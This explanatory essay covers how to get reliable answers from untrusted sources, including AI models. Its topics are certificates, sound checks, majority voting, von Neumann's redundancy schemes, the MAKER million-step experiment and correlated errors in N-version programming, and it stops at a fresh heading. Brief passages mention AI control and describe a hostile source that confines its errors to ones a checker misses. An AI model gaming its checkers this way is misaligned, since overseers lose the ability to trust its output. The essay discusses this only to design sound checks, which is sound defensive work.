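# Getting reliable results from AI systems you cannot trust: redundancy, cross-checking and error correction

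## What does it mean to rely on a source you do not trust?

Several branches of computer science and engineering study how to get correct results from machines, programs or people that sometimes return wrong ones. The methods developed around telephone exchanges and early computers, and engineers now apply them to AI models. Typically, one party wants an answer that another can produce, but lacks the time, money or skill to redo the work and check that the answer is right. At best, it can do a small fraction of that work.

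Renting computers can mean relying on a source you do not trust. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) describes a graduate student who rents a hundred computers for twelve hours, for less than $200, to analyse genome data. The student sees the results but not how the machines produced them. The provider's systems are so large and complex that some errors are likely, and the provider has no strong incentive to prevent them. From outside, a corrupted disk and a malicious operator can look the same. *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (Setty, Blumberg and Walfish) gives the further example of volunteer computing, in which people lend spare computer time to research projects and some of them return wrong answers. The same problem arises with AI models. The essay *Automation and Validation* (2025) argues that an AI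 that does correct work 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided that someone can identify the other 10%.

The receiver is the party that wants the answer. The source supplies it, and may be a program, a worker, a server or an AI model. The checker is the procedure, person or model that decides whether the receiver accepts the answer. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence". By that definition, a receiver that does not trust its source still depends on it, but wants grounds other than the source's word for accepting each answer.

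Sometimes the source can supply such grounds itself, in the form of a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose a program has to decide whether a club can split into two teams with no two rivals on the same team. A bare "no" gives the receiver nothing to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the graph version of this puzzle to show what a better program returns. If the answer is yes, the program returns the two teams, and the receiver checks the list of rivalries for a pair on the same team. If the answer is no, it returns a ring of an odd number of members, each a rival of the next. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, and with an odd number of members they can't. The receiver does not need to know how the program found the ring, or why such a ring always exists when the split is impossible.

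Abstention means that the receiver gets no answer because the protocol found none it could accept. Collusion means that two or more sources coordinate their answers against the receiver.

### Random and adversarial faults

Suppose one calculator errs at random, once in a thousand sums. Someone has rigged another to err only on the sum that the receiver's money depends on.

If we test both calculators on 3,000 other sums, the first has about a 95% chance of making at least one error, while the second will make none. The dangerous calculator will therefore probably score better than the sloppy one. Doing the important sum twice helps with the first calculator, because if its errors are independent, both runs go wrong only about once in a million times. It doesn't help with the second, which gives the same wrong answer both times.

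The first calculator has a random fault, an error that does not depend on what would harm or fool the receiver. The second has an adversarial fault, which can be any behaviour at all, including lies chosen to do the most damage and coordinated with other sources. Much of the theory starts from one or the other. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) assumed that every component fails with the same fixed probability, independently of everything else, though he wrote that it would be much more realistic to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the whole network. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) instead assumes adversarial faults. The problem is to find a method that lets generals agree on a battle plan even when some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish".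 Engineers have called adversarial faults Byzantine ever since.

Many real errors fall between these two. Avižienis and colleagues list deliberate faults without malice, such as a designer's decision to accept a known weakness to save money, and faults caused by incompetence. A design flaw in a processor also involves no malice, but every copy of the chip goes wrong on the same inputs, so comparing two copies does not reveal the mistake. Errors are correlated when several sources make them on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Correlated errors can do much of the same damage as an adversary.

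The receiver can seldom tell from outside whether a fault is adversarial. Planning for adversarial faults is therefore a precaution and doesn't imply that the source is malicious. A method that withstands any behaviour also withstands carelessness, though it usually needs more resources or requires more of the receiver.

### From relay computers to AI models

McConnell and colleagues trace the idea of checking a result without repeating the work to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which gave a partial test for multiplication. The modern history begins with hardware. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, showed how a few extra digits let a machine locate and repair an error in a message, and von Neumann, in lectures published in 1956, worked out how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Lamport and colleagues' work on Byzantine agreement extended the subject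 to parts that send conflicting information to different recipients. For software, Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, studied how to check a program's output without first proving the program correct. All of these ideas are now applied to AI models. For instance, when a model writes a formal mathematical proof, a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (a program that checks each step of the logic) can reject a faulty one. A research field called AI control studies how to get useful work out of AI models that may be hostile.

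### Measuring success

Four quantities describe how well a method works. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. A false alarm is a right answer that the checker rejects or flags. The abstention rate is the share of questions on which the receiver gets no answer. The workload is the receiver's checking plus any extra work the source must do to make that checking possible.

Any one of these means little without the others. A checker can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything, or every false alarm by accepting everything. Certificates add another source of false alarms. McConnell and colleagues point out that if a program returns the right answer with a faulty certificate, the receiver has to reject both because it cannot tell which is bad.

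In a hypothetical example, a source is right 90% of the time, and a checker lets through 5% of its wrong answers and rejects 2% of its right ones. The receiver discards whatever the checker rejects. Out of 1,000 answers, 882 of the 900 right ones and 5 of the 100 wrong ones get through. About 0.6% of the 887 answers the receiver keeps are wrong, compared with 10% without the checker, but the receiver has no answer to the other 113 questions.

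Whether 113 gaps are tolerable depends on the job. Gaps like these led Hamming to error correction. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two relay computers with 8,900 relays between them. Two or three relays failed each day, roughly one failure in every two to three million operations. Self-checking circuits caught the failures, so no undetected errors got into the results. But the machines ran unattended at night and over weekends, and a caught failure often stopped a computation until someone came in.

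Correcting errors also raises the risk of accepting a wrong message, as Hamming's codes show. Suppose that any two valid messages differ in at least five digits. The receiver can either correct up to two wrong digits or discard every invalid message, which detects up to four wrong digits. Three wrong digits can leave a message closer to another valid message than to the original, so a receiver that corrects errors would change it into the wrong one. A receiver that only detects errors would discard it. With the same code, the receiver therefore chooses between abstaining more often and accepting more false messages.

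### Soundness

The 5% in the invented example is an average over the errors that the source happens to make. A hostile source that knows the checker well can limit itself to errors that the checker misses. All 100 wrong answers then get through, and a little over 10% of the answers the receiver keeps are wrong. This is slightly worse than having no checker, because the checker still rejects 18 right answers.

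A check is sound if there is a limit on the chance that it accepts a wrong result, whatever the source does. Walfish and Blumberg require this for outsourced computing. A protocol may not assume that the source follows the rules, and the receiver should reject a wrong result with high probability. They contrast this with spam detection, which relies on a model of bad behaviour. The designer of a sound check doesn't have to foresee the source's tricks, because the check is based on a description of the correct result.

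Where the bound involves a probability, that probability has to come from the receiver's own random choices. If the source can predict the questions, it can prepare answers to those and get everything else wrong. The protocols that Walfish and Blumberg survey therefore reveal their questions bit by bit, make the source commit to its answers before it receives the questions, or encrypt the questions. Repetition then makes a wrong answer much less likely to go undetected. If a wrong answer has at most a one in four chance of surviving each round of fresh random questions, regardless of the source's behaviour and the results of earlier rounds, it has at most a one in a million chance of surviving ten rounds.

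A sound check covers only the statement it checks. *Automation and Validation* reports that formally verified collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme rested on unrealistic assumptions, such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The proof assistant had checked the proof correctly, but the theorem did not match real flight conditions. Soundness also does not force a source to answer, so a hostile source that cannot get a lie past the checker can still send rubbish or nothing.

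### Jobs that are easy to check and jobs that are not

If you ask a source for two factors of 8,051 and it returns 83 and 97, you can check the answer by multiplying them. The same check works for a number with hundreds of digits, where finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computing but multiplying them takes almost none. The source's motives do not matter, because two wrong factors cannot multiply to the right number.

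A receiver that asks for a summary of a thousand fifty-page documents will not read them all to check it, since that would take about 1,670 hours at two minutes a page. It can ask for a page reference for every sentence and check those, which works fairly well against invented claims. Omissions are harder to catch, because if the summary leaves out the one damaging clause, in document 612, no reference will lead the receiver to it. Reading fifty documents at random would expose a source that is careless throughout, but it has a 95% chance of missing document 612. Two competent readers may also disagree about what belongs in a summary, so there is no exact standard to check against. AI models add a further difficulty, because their text reads plausibly whether or not it is right.

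Claims of the form "there is nothing more" can be easy to check, even though they seem harder than claims of the form "here it is". In the club puzzle, even the negative answer has a short certificate. Whether such a certificate exists depends on the job, and often somebody has to discover it. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred algorithms that supply certificates, and of many problems for which nobody had yet found one.

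### What a receiver can draw on

When the receiver can check answers with little effort, it can take them from a single source of unknown trustworthiness, using the methods of certificates and proofs. Otherwise it has to rely on something else, and each alternative supports a different family of methods and fails in a different way.

The value of voting among several sources depends on whether they err independently. Walfish and Blumberg warn that machines in cloud computing often share the same hardware and software, so copies of a computation may fail together.

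Having at least one honest source among several helps in a different way, even if the receiver can't tell which one it is. If that source is also competent enough to answer correctly, a receiver that accepts only unanimous answers will never accept a wrong one, because the honest source will not give that answer. But any single dishonest source can block every answer by disagreeing. To get answers as well as safety, the receiver needs a larger share of honest sources or a practical way to settle disputes. Much of the theory of dishonest groups concerns how large that share must be.

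The receiver may have a small supply of trusted labour, such as a few hours of an expert's time or a weaker AI model that the receiver has good reason to trust. The receiver can use this labour to question the source about its answer or to do spot checks, fully verifying a randomly chosen part of the work. Spot checks work well when wrong answers are fairly common, but they can easily miss a single important error.

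Penalties can make up for some of that weakness. If the source stands to lose a payment or a contract, and cannot predict which answers the receiver will inspect, even rare inspection may make cheating not worth the risk. This works only if the source values what it would lose and the receiver can impose the loss after finding the error. Penalties do not prevent honest mistakes that the source cannot avoid.

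## How much reliability does voting among copies add?

Suppose the receiver puts the same question to three copies of a source and accepts whatever answer at least two of them give. Each copy is right with probability p and errs independently of the others. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three may be the one that errs. The majority is right in either case, so its probability of being right is the sum of the two. If each copy is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 72.9% plus 24.3%, or 97.2%, of the time.

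For any odd number n of copies, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

over every i larger than n/2. Here i counts the copies that are right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose them. Five copies at 90% accuracy reach 99.1%, and seven reach 99.7%. Good sources gain proportionally more than mediocre ones. Three copies turn a small error rate q into roughly 3q², so an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, but one of 1% falls to 0.03%. Copies that share their mistakes, or that lie, will do worse than these figures.

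When each copy is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single copy. At 40% accuracy, the same formula gives 35.2% for three copies and 31.7% for five. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, for juries that choose between two options. If each juror is independently right more than half the time, the jury's accuracy rises towards 100% as it grows. If each is right less than half the time, accuracy falls towards zero, so a single juror is more accurate than any larger jury.

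With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. Anchan and Sen (2026) note in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that choosing the most common answer sometimes succeeds where a strict majority vote fails, because the wrong votes split. Suppose a source is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers. In a hundred votes, the right answer gets about forty and each wrong one about ten. Choosing the most common answer tends to work when the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. The receiver can't tell from the votes alone whether this is the case, because a landslide for a wrong answer looks the same as a landslide for the right one.

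Researchers have applied this kind of vote to language models since 2022, under the name self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times, choosing its words with some randomness. A program then extracts the final answer from each attempt, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. This suits questions with short answers, such as a number.

### Correcting errors at every stage

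A single vote at the end does little for a long job. Suppose a job has a thousand steps, each done correctly 99.9% of the time, and any error spoils the result. One run succeeds 37% of the time. If three copies each do the whole job and vote at the end, at least two of them are right only 31% of the time, because majority voting lowers reliability when each voter is right less than half the time. If the copies instead vote after every step and all continue from the winning answer, the job succeeds 99.7% of the time, with the same number of steps carried out.

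Von Neumann worked out what this requires when the voting machinery is also unreliable. He first showed how errors accumulate in a memory cell that copies its own state once per cycle. If the cell copies wrongly 1% of the time, the probability that it holds the right value is 57% after 100 cycles and keeps falling toward 50%.

In von Neumann's first design, three copies of a circuit feed a component that outputs whatever the majority of them output. This component fails as often as any other, with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the result of the vote is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), where 3η² − 2η³ is the earlier three-copy formula written for errors. When ε is small, the error rate settles at about ε + 3ε² over many rounds of voting. Once ε exceeds one sixth, the voters add errors faster than they remove them. Von Neumann's proof that the method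 works for every circuit requires components that fail less than 0.73% of the time. The circuits became impractically large because each further layer of logic roughly tripled the number of components. A calculation 160 steps deep multiplied the number of components by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

His second design replaces every wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal. Each operation then has two stages. The first computes wire by wire and can increase the share of wrong wires. If 20% of the wires in each of two incoming bundles are wrong, 40% of the outgoing wires may be wrong. The second stage reduces the errors by shuffling the wires, since those from the same component share its errors, and taking majority votes among groups of three. If the voters work, this cuts a 20% share of wrong wires to about 10%, and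 a second pass cuts it to 3%.

The repair has to follow every operation, because voting pulls a bundle of wires towards the value most of them carry. Once more than half are wrong, further votes make the rest wrong too.

Von Neumann estimated how much redundancy a computer would need if it had 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating 200,000 times a second and failing once in 200 operations. To average eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of 14,000 wires. Adding a quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He considered the scheme impractical with the technology of his day.

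### A million steps without an error

Like these components, language models fail at some low rate, and a long job gives them many chances to fail. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built called MAKER, which corrects errors after every step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

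Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it, and an ordinary program copies both into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the reasoning from earlier calls, so it is as short at move 900,000 as at move 9. Meyerson and colleagues tested several models with increasing numbers of disks, and the error rate per move stayed roughly level.

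The program repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two votes count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

Before counting a vote, the program discards any response that is malformed or too long. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. The reasoning in the long responses had usually become confused early and then repeated itself. These responses were too rare to affect average accuracy much. Discarding them helped mainly because they tended to occur on the same moves, where several wrong votes could have been counted together.

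To see how reliable a lead of k makes each step, assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, and the probability that the right answer wins is therefore

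1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Collecting votes until one answer leads by a set margin is more efficient than using a fixed panel, because it adds votes only on steps where the copies disagree. If each copy is 90% accurate, stopping at a lead of two gives the right answer 98.8% of the time and takes 2.4 votes on average. A fixed panel of three gives the right answer 97.2% of the time.

A perfect run requires every step to succeed, so its probability is the one above raised to the power s, where s is the number of steps. For the twenty-disk puzzle and a model that errs on 1% of its moves, the formula gives:

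| Lead required (k) | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | practically none | 1.0 |
| 2 | 107 | practically none | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Each extra vote of lead divides the expected number of errors by 99, so a job 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead, k, therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Since the number of calls per step is roughly proportional to k, the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. With a lead of four, the whole puzzle takes about 4.3 million calls.

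MAKER needs so few copies partly because an ordinary program counts the votes and practically never miscounts. If von Neumann could have assumed a perfect counter, a lead of six votes would have met the target for which he needed 14,000 wires.

The cost formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive also shows why each call should cover only one move. If a call covered a thousand moves, two responses would count as agreeing only if all thousand matched. At a 1% error rate per move, almost every response would contain a mistake, usually in a different place from the others. The formula implies that the job would then be more than ten thousand times as expensive as with one move per call.

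### The twenty-disk run

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Of the models they tested from large commercial developers, it had by far the lowest projected cost, including the votes, although o3-mini made fewer errors per move. They set k to 3, which gave a projected chance of success of at least 95%. By the formula, that requires an error rate below about 0.36%.

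The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Voting settled most moves within the first three rounds, and after that the number still undecided fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and here the model often mistook the bottom disk of one stack for the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto a stack that had disk 2 on top, which is illegal. Some of these wrong responses put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so they counted as different answers and split the wrong vote. The right answer eventually won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples. They could not explain why this move was so much harder than the others. In an earlier test, the model attempted the same 10,000 random moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. But 10,000 moves is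 less than 1% of the puzzle, and a test of that size can easily miss a few hard ones.

The baseline in the November 2025 paper was a single model that wrote out the whole solution in one response. The best reasoning models of that year could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks. We can infer little about later models from this comparison, but the arithmetic of voting does not depend on it.

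### What made the puzzle suitable

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. They also decided in advance what counted as a step. And every step had exactly one right answer, which a program could compare character by character. (A short program can solve the whole puzzle, as they acknowledge. They chose it to measure reliability.)

They also state Condorcet's condition that, at each step, no wrong answer may be more likely than the right one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where this condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces in each block, the solution has only 195 moves, and the prompt again contained the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini chose one move per call, and the chosen move needed a lead of three votes. The model solved 76%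 of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and adding votes only reinforced the mistake. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move measured. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to predict that stepwise voting will work, because a single move that the model usually gets wrong can stop the whole run.

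Pushkin and Abbé got better results by giving the model more context when the copies disagreed. If the first votes on a move are not unanimous, their method has the model play eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. It then counts what these longer sequences imply for the disputed move. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may detect. Success rose to 100%, 56% and 76% on the three sizes. The method still accepts a wrong move if the first votes all agree on it.

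Anchan and Sen model the reliability that a system loses when the summary passed from one call to the next leaves out something the next call needs. Voting cannot restore the missing fact, because every copy reads the same incomplete summary. If such omissions spoil even one step in a million, a million-step run has at most a 37% chance of being perfect, however reliable the vote is. In the Towers of Hanoi the loss is practically zero because the next call needs only the position and the previous move, but few office jobs have such a short and complete summary.

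The vote also has to cover everything that passes from step to step. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through a chain of 196 operations. One model kept track of the intermediate results, while fresh copies did each piece of arithmetic three times and voted. The overwhelming cause of failed runs was that the first model carried an intermediate result forward incorrectly, and those runs still failed when every arithmetic error was corrected. MAKER leaves no such part unprotected, because its copies vote on the new position of the disks as part of each answer.

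In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let the model choose the steps. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on which split to use. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has one right answer, so the experiment relaxes only one of the conditions.

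### Voting on open-ended work

Voting by exact match fails when a good answer can take many forms. Ten good summaries of a report are ten different texts, so each gets only one vote. Several papers from 2026 therefore explore looser tests of agreement.

For computer programs, there is a fairly strict test of agreement. *Semantic Voting* (2026) runs the candidate programs on the same test inputs and groups them by their outputs, so two programs written in different ways can count as votes for the same answer. A language model suggests the kinds of input to try, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates. Programs that differ only on untested inputs will still count as agreeing.

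For ordinary prose, *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) and *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A cluster of nearby answers then serves as the majority. This method can count contradictory answers as agreeing, because two reports that differ by one "not" may get similar numbers even though only one of them can be right.

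All three methods vote once, on finished answers, so they don't protect against errors that build up along the way. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that intervenes at every step of long tasks, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. At each turn, one model proposes four or eight possible actions. A second model reads them all and picks the one it judges most likely to make progress, and the computer executes only that one. This improved accuracy by 5–10%. With only two candidates per turn, the results were much the same as with one.

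This method keeps MAKER's stepwise structure but replaces the vote with a judge's choice. The judges were also stronger models than the ones that proposed the actions. On their own, the judges solved about 82% and 88% of the tasks, compared with 47% and 73% for the proposers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judge's greater ability, and a receiver with access to the stronger model could give it the whole task instead. Bhandari and colleagues regard the method as closer to a thought experiment than a practical tool because it needs extra computing at every turn. More candidates give the judge more to choose from but do not make it a better judge, so the receiver has no setting like MAKER's k that it can raise until the error rate is low enough.

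## What happens when the copies make the same mistakes?

The voting formulas so far assume that each copy errs independently. Copies that share training, data or instructions often make the same mistakes, so extra votes improve reliability much less than the formulas imply.

The correlation r measures how strongly the errors of two sources coincide. When r is 0, an error by one source gives no information about whether the other is wrong. When r is 1, both are always wrong on the same inputs. If each source is wrong 10% of the time and r is 0.5, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time.

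With n sources and an average pairwise correlation of r, the votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Fifteen sources at r = 0.5 are worth 15/8, or fewer than two. As n grows, the value approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand sources are worth no more than two independent ones.

The formula comes from the variance of the share of wrong votes. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. Correlated votes cancel out less, so the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one vote. The formula gives the smaller number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. Statisticians make the same correction for surveys that include several members of one household.

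The majority's error rate depends on how the errors are spread across the questions, so the effective number of votes alone does not determine it.

### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

Sources can make the same mistakes without communicating. Suppose that 1% of the inputs to a program are hard, and that separate teams each write a version that fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Two versions fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions is wrong as often as a single version, because at least two of the three fail on half of the hard inputs.

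More generally, let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The failures are independent only if that variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee published this argument in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller later extended it to teams that use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, in which case two versions can fail together as rarely as they would if their failures were independent, or more rarely.

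Varying difficulty also limits how much a vote among language models can achieve. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that a model's chance of error depends partly on a difficulty that all models share and partly on luck of its own. They prove that as the number of models grows, the error rate falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is the share of the variation that the models have in common, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 90% accurate, the floor is 0.2% if ρ is 0.2, 3.5% if it is 0.5 and 7.6% if it is 0.8. A majority of fifteen independent models with the same accuracy would be wrong only about 0.003% of the time. The floor consists of the questions that each model is more likely than not to get wrong, where more votes do not help.

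### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming applies voting to software. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and some Swedish railway signals, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that voting would make up for lower quality in the individual programs, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

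Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption behind these plans. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results along the way. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

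The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

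About half of the faults found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but these programs compared numbers with limited precision, which changed the results in borderline cases. The programs also had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one point, the other two can lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

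Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other participants. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may make the remaining faults more alike, because it removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

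### The critics and the reply

The experiment covered a single problem, the programs were about a thousand lines at most, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. Their chief critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his former students. These critics objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) quotes their objections and answers them.

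The critics blamed a "casual programming process", "classroom programmers" and too little testing. In their own experiment at UCLA, they said, six teams had followed stricter rules and produced few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200-test screening, and that the resulting failure rates were lower than any the UCLA group had published. They also argued that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not reported how often its programs failed together. NASA researchers, working with one of the critics, later ran that analysis on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and they also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

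Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. This matters if the receiver can accept getting no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that has to act also fails when it produces no output. In any case, counting the votes on each of the 241 results separately gave the same failure figures, and two programs that are both wrong on a yes-or-no result always agree.

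Stricter methods might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no controlled comparison to show it. Knight and Leveson had not claimed that voting was useless, and in their experiment it improved reliability considerably. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have failed on about one in a million. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of nearly 40.

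### Why testing cannot settle the question

American aviation rules allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) explain why no practical test can establish that a set of programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

If three programs each fail once in a million inputs and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. A tester can calculate this by measuring the individual rates and multiplying. If the failures aren't independent, the tester has to measure how often each pair fails together instead. For the voting system to be as reliable as the rules require, those joint failures must happen less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Measuring them therefore takes as long as testing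 a single program to that standard.

Butler and Finelli give an example of how a long test can mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing is less than a million hours, so it would probably reveal no coincident failures. Engineers who then assumed the programs failed independently would expect about three system failures in ten billion hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times as high. Although experiments can detect dependence between programs, they cannot show that it is low enough for such a system.

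Most AI work doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft. If a user can tolerate one shared error per thousand answers, they can test the sources on 3,000 questions with known answers. If the test finds no shared errors, the user can be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit. This holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones and the sources behave the same way on both.

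### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Coding agents, which are AI models with software that lets them write and run programs, have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of them never failed. However, two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

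Programs written in different languages still failed on some of the same inputs. There were 146 mixed-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues conclude that many of the shared failures came from weaknesses in the specification, but their detailed analysis only partly supports this. They found an ambiguity in how to compare angles near a threshold, but the most common mistake was an error in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Developers can rewrite an unclear specification, and disagreements between versions help them find the unclear passages, but a clearer text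 would not necessarily prevent the geometry error.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for a majority vote of three. Of the groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Most of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, accounting for more than half of all individual failures, while the other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. The Rust programs, whose only faults were in the two circle conditions, also failed together on 419 inputs. Voting seems to have removed almost every other kind of failure but to have done nothing when two of the three programs shared the mistake about circles.

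Individually, the agents' programs failed 387 times in a million, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. But majority votes among three of the agents' programs failed more often than the students' had, 131 times in a million compared with about 40. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tests and reference programs, but it suggests that the agents' mistakes were more alike. Choosing programs from a good source would have helped more than voting, since none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed.

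*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers many more tasks. The researchers had twelve models write programs for 224 competition problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They put the reliability of a single remaining program at an average of 88% across the problems. Majority voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

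When all the programs in a vote came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of that possible gain. Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped somewhat, and varying the prompt made little difference. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights, was 98% reliable alone and 97% reliable when its programs voted with those of GPT-4.1-mini.

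Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault: they used totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout. Test results can therefore make a group of programs look more diverse than it is.

### Which models share their errors?

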